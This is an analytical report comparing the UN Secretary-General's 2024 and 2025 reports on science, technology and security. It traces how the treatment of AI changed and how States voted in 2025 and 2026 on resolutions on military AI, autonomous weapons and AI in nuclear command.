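The Secretary-General expanded the material on biology and chemistry. In paragraph 32 he pointed to cloud laboratories, where scientists run experiments remotely on equipment they don't own. In paragraph 33 he warned that AI tools for designing proteins might let people develop agents that evade export controls. This is plausible because such controls often depend on lists of known materials, and a redesigned toxin might do the same harm without being on a list. Language models might also help people find materials and information for biological weapons.

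For the first time, he mentioned efforts to measure this danger. He wrote that companies developing language models had begun preliminary risk assessments, and that some national AI safety institutes had made similar ones. His footnote cites two studies from January 2024, one by OpenAI and one by RAND, which is a research organisation rather than a language model company. He did not report what either study found.

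On chemistry, paragraph 36 describes language models that can plan how to make a molecule, including by working backwards from the finished product to its ingredients, and can help design and automate the experiments. The Secretary-General cited a 2025 paper on a robotic "AI chemist", whereas his 2024 warning about automated synthesis had no source. He also added a benefit, saying that models that predict a chemical's structure and properties could help investigators trace a substance and check compliance with the ban on chemical weapons.

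### The new chapter on cooperation

Paragraphs 71 to 85 form a chapter on international cooperation, which replaces the 2024 report's chapter on convergence. The Secretary-General divided the help States can give one another into four kinds: equipment and infrastructure, national policies and laws, training, and support for taking part in international talks. A country with few AI specialists might need computers and data, as well as a diplomat who can follow the debate in Geneva.

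Much of the chapter summarises the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future in which governments promised to close digital divides. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI training and resources for countries that lack them. The chapter then covers cooperation on network security, biology, chemistry, outer space and small arms.

In 2024 the Secretary-General presented the release of open AI models as a possible security risk, but in paragraph 77 of the 2025 report he named them as an example of digital public goods that deserve investment. Both views can be right, because the same free model could help a government translate school materials into a local language and help a criminal group write malicious software. The Secretary-General added that cooperation should minimise the misuse of digital technologies, but he did not apply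 this to open models.

In paragraph 78, the Secretary-General turned to military AI and recalled that resolution 79/239 calls on States to voluntarily share good practices with developing countries. For example, an army that has learned to test target-recognition software could teach its methods to one that is about to buy such software. This might prevent accidents, but it might also encourage more armies to adopt the technology, a possibility he did not discuss.

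The chapter takes up India's old concern about access to technology again in a milder form, with offers of training and money instead of complaints about exclusive export controls. Some of the language comes from the Pact, including the aim, repeated almost word for word in paragraph 90, that all States should "safely and securely seize the benefits" of technology. The Secretary-General did not explain why he had replaced the chapter on convergence.

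### What disappeared

The table compares the two editions on the main points about AI, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Subject | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | Broad working definition (5) |
| Military systems in use | "Increasing reports" (6) | Five kinds tested or fielded (6) |
| Distinction, proportionality and precaution | Risks from AI in targeting (7) | None |
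| Language models | AI and cyberattacks (8, 80) | Biology and chemistry (33, 36) |
| Open AI models | Possible security risk (8) | Public good (77) |
| Bias | Social bias, including gender and racial bias (9, 98) | "Harmful biases" in data (8) |
| Human control | Dispute among States (76–77) | None |
| AI in nuclear command | Several routes to accidental war (89–94) | None |
| Convergence | Separate chapter (72–94) | Scattered mentions and a recommendation (32, 33, 61, 88) |
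| International cooperation | No separate chapter | Separate chapter (71–85) |

The Secretary-General kept some of the old convergence chapter, moving its material on AI in biology, chemistry and network security to the chapters on those fields. He dropped its material on human control and nuclear command. The 2025 report has no nuclear chapter where nuclear command could have gone, but human control would have fitted easily into the section on AI and autonomy.

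The Secretary-General also stopped connecting humanitarian law with AI. He mentioned that law in paragraph 12, on drones in populated areas, and in paragraph 22, on cyber operations in war. In the AI section he still listed biased data and faulty sensors as concerns for peace and security, but he no longer connected them with unlawful attacks.

In the 2025 report, somebody evidently removed the sentences on gender and racial bias from 2024 text that UNODA otherwise kept. Paragraph 11 repeats the 2024 account of the Group of Governmental Experts' mandate almost exactly, but leaves out the sentence in which the Group linked biased data to compliance with the law. Paragraph 91 repeats the 2024 recommendation on reviews of science and technology without its last sentence, which was on social bias. The Secretary-General gave no reason for these or any of the other cuts.

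Human control, nuclear command and gender bias are missing from the 2025 report, but they all appear in A/80/78 and in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), dated 23 July 2025, one day after the annual report. The Board, which advises the Secretary-General, was alarmed at the idea of AI in nuclear command, and it named gender and race in its warning about biased AI. It also considered artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that could surpass human intelligence and act on its own. Neither annual edition covers that subject.

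The Secretary-General may therefore have made the cuts because these other reports cover the same subjects. In resolution 79/23 the UN General Assembly mentioned the need to avoid duplication in the UN's assessments of technology, but it didn't tell him to remove anything. The other reports also don't fully replace what was cut. In A/80/78 he summarised governments' concerns about AI in nuclear command in one short paragraph, without the detailed account of false alarms and hacked warning systems that he had given in 2024.

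The recommendations also became more cautious. In 2024 the United Nations Secretary-General wrote that governance frameworks "should be put into place" and, in the first person, urged States to act on his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. He left both statements out of the 2025 report and instead encouraged States to take unspecified "concrete measures" to follow international law, as they had promised in the Pact. In paragraph 88 he still wrote that governments pay too little attention to the convergence of technologies and recommended that they find forums to discuss it, but he removed the chapter that explained the issues they would need to discuss.

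## What States did with the reports, from late 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, three months after the 2025 edition came out, India asked the First Committee to renew its request for the annual report. *Statement by India on the Thematic Debate* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) calls the report the UN's "flag-ship product" and says it had been instrumental in the Disarmament Commission's talks on emerging technologies. India is the main sponsor of the series, and the statement gives no example of a finding that the Commission had used. The claim is still plausible, because the Commission was discussing the same technologies at the time.

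The delegate also argued that governments can't easily regulate these technologies together, because national programmes and private companies develop them. India therefore wanted flexible rules, including "soft law" (non-binding standards such as codes of conduct), and partnerships with industry. An annual overview suits this approach because it informs all governments without binding them.

### Resolution 80/22 and the right to technology

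The Committee adopted India's draft without a vote on 6 November 2025. The General Assembly also adopted it without a vote on 1 December, as resolution 80/22. Only 14 of the Committee's 63 drafts that year passed without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

Four governments joined the consensus but explained their positions (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three accepted the need to understand the benefits and challenges of new technology, but they read the "rights" in India's text as only those set out in the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They said States must exercise these rights in line with their non-proliferation obligations, and that none of the treaties entitles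 a State to obtain technology or sensitive materials from another State. On this reading, a supplier could refuse to sell a civilian reactor to a country that has the right to build one.

Iran's delegate considered the current text unbalanced, wanted more for importing countries and asked for further changes. The delegate accepted that some scientific advances could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but objected to "exclusive and ad hoc" export control regimes and called for universal guidelines that all States would negotiate. India had used almost the same terms in its divisive 2006 draft.

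Neither statement mentioned AI or the Secretary-General's report. The four governments were continuing the old argument about trade in technology, so their reservations are not evidence of what they thought of the 2025 edition. The consensus is also weak evidence that other States agreed with the report, since a government can accept an annual report either because it finds it useful or because nothing in it requires a change of policy.

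### Three days of talks on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea asked for slightly more in their draft successor to resolution 79/239, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Companies, academics, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross could join States in the exchanges, and UNODA would send the First Committee a factual summary. The Secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $77,600, mostly for conference services such as interpretation.

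Delegates were to discuss observations and conclusions from a report by the Secretary-General, evidently the separate report on military AI (A/80/78) rather than the annual one. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors wanted to proceed step by step, without assuming a fixed endpoint.

The Committee approved the draft by 163 votes to 5, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it in the Assembly. Only two States had opposed resolution 79/239 a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) described resolution 80/58 and the one on nuclear command as pioneering efforts to understand the consequences of military AI.

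The American delegate said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States feared the resolution would be a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American forces, which it argued would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate pointed to the US military's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

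The American objection makes sense only as a prediction about what might follow the three days of informal talks, since the talks themselves don't control anything. The sponsors had left room for that worry by declining to name an endpoint. Yet on the same morning the United States joined the consensus on India's text, under which the UN describes military AI every year. It apparently accepted UN reporting on the subject but opposed having the UN convene governments to discuss what to do.

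The American delegate also complained that a separate UN report on digital security mentioned gender, and promised to keep opposing such references. The Secretary-General had removed the sentences on gender bias from his annual report more than three months earlier, so the complaint doesn't explain the removal, but it does show that a major power opposed this kind of language.

Russia's objections were more detailed. Its delegate regarded "responsible use" of AI as a Western concept and said its criteria, such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy", did not appear in international humanitarian law. Russia also considered it unacceptable to exaggerate the dangers of AI in weapons, arguing that it could reduce errors and miscalculation. The delegate offered no test results to support this argument. Several States had expressed a similar view in A/80/78.

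The delegate also doubted that the talks were worth the money, because States could discuss military AI at the Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. Russia cited as a warning the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where it said a limited number of States had repeated well-known positions. Stop Killer Robots counted about half the UN's members in attendance. The complaint about repetition is harder to dismiss, because the consultations had no mandate to produce a text.

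Belarus abstained for related reasons. Its delegate said the sponsors had not defined their key concepts or distinguished between classes of weapon, and preferred to leave the subject to the Group of Governmental Experts and the Disarmament Commission. Iran, which also abstained, thought governments understood too little about AI to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, applied to it in full, and wanted a comprehensive study first.

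### Doubts among the supporters

Some governments that voted for the military AI text had reservations about its wording. Mexico, like Russia, disliked the phrase "responsible use", but for a different reason. States had not yet agreed what the phrase meant, and Mexico didn't want the sponsors to settle its meaning in advance. It also worried that countries already using military AI would set the standards for everyone else.

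Mexico and Egypt both wanted stronger language on human control. Mexico's delegate complained that clear references to it had met resistance, and Egypt's said that States must not dilute the concept where human life is at stake. Egypt also objected to treating the opportunities of military AI as equal to its risks. The Secretary-General had left this dispute out of his 2025 report, but these governments still considered it unresolved.

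States also disagreed about which law applies. India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs that mention human rights law, arguing that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. The United States rejected the same references. The difference could affect how armies use AI, because a targeting program that complied with humanitarian law could easily violate human rights law. Humanitarian law generally allows a soldier to attack an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, while human rights law generally allows police to kill only to protect life.

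### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

In two other texts adopted on 1 December, the General Assembly asked for more than an annual report. In resolution 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons, it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". The Group of Governmental Experts was already working on those elements. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the resolution's concerns, including an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of such weapons to non-State actors.

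Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in the Assembly. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The Associated Press later described Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop AI weapons.

The text on AI in nuclear command divided States much more. Its main demand is that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that include AI, until States have eliminated nuclear weapons (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). It does not specify how much human involvement is enough, so a system that gives an officer only a few seconds to check a computer's warning might satisfy it.

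The table compares the four texts. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining, and come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Subject | Main request | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | An annual report | No vote | No vote |
| Military AI | Three days of talks | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
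| Autonomous weapons | Finish elements of a possible agreement | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| AI in nuclear command | Keep human control and oversight | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the nuclear resolution in the Assembly. Five of these States have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The resolution has majority support, but most of the governments that would have to carry it out opposed it.

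The French, British and American votes seem inconsistent with their 2022 pledge to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but they don't prove that the three countries have abandoned it. The three had written the pledge themselves as their own policy, while the resolution was a demand from other States and was tied to the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will, they also requested votes on several other nuclear disarmament texts that autumn, so they may have objected more to the disarmament setting than to the principle of human control. Even so, they were unwilling to endorse a similar commitment for every nuclear-armed State.

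### The 2026 edition and new evidence on biology

The next annual report was due by 31 August 2026. As of March 2026, the United Nations still listed its preparation as "Not started". The two previous editions were dated late July, so that status did not by itself indicate a delay.

The 2025 report had warned that language models might help people develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues tested a related question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

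This is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It fits Puscas's point about laboratory workers' tacit knowledge. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and this one did not test trained biologists with the same help. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable.

Developers' later judgements were less reassuring. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump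 in ability.

These are a company's assessments of what its models might enable, while Hong and colleagues measured what beginners managed with older ones, so both can be right. The Secretary-General's cautious "might" still fits the evidence, but he does not distinguish between finding information, which a language model can do well, and using it successfully in a laboratory.

### Autumn 2026 and the Geneva decision

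The First Committee returned to these subjects in autumn 2026. It approved China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology, where the dispute over export controls had moved. A Hindi-language report by CRI (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, says that China had put the resolution forward for the fourth time since 2021 and that it had broad international support, but the report's source is the Chinese foreign ministry. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour, which is seven more than in the Committee's 2025 vote.

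The more important decision came in Geneva on 21 November, when a week-long conference under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The conference did not launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the meeting.

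About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. Under the Convention's consensus rule, a single objection could block a decision. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 80/57 despite six votes against, but that resolution could only urge the parties in Geneva to act.

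Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how much they had gained. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the decision a "significant achievement", but acknowledged it fell short of the Secretary-General's hopes for a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

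Both reactions are reasonable. Elaborating an accord normally means working on its text, which goes further than the May 2025 exchange of views in New York. But the parties have given themselves two more years and kept the consensus rule, so the governments that prevented a firm commitment in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Armies can use autonomous weapons before the talks finish. Activists told the Associated Press that some forces had already used armed drones that can strike targets independently, though not widely. The Geneva decision concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, so it leaves out programs that recommend targets to an officer. The Assembly's plan for those programs in 2026 was the three days of informal talks.
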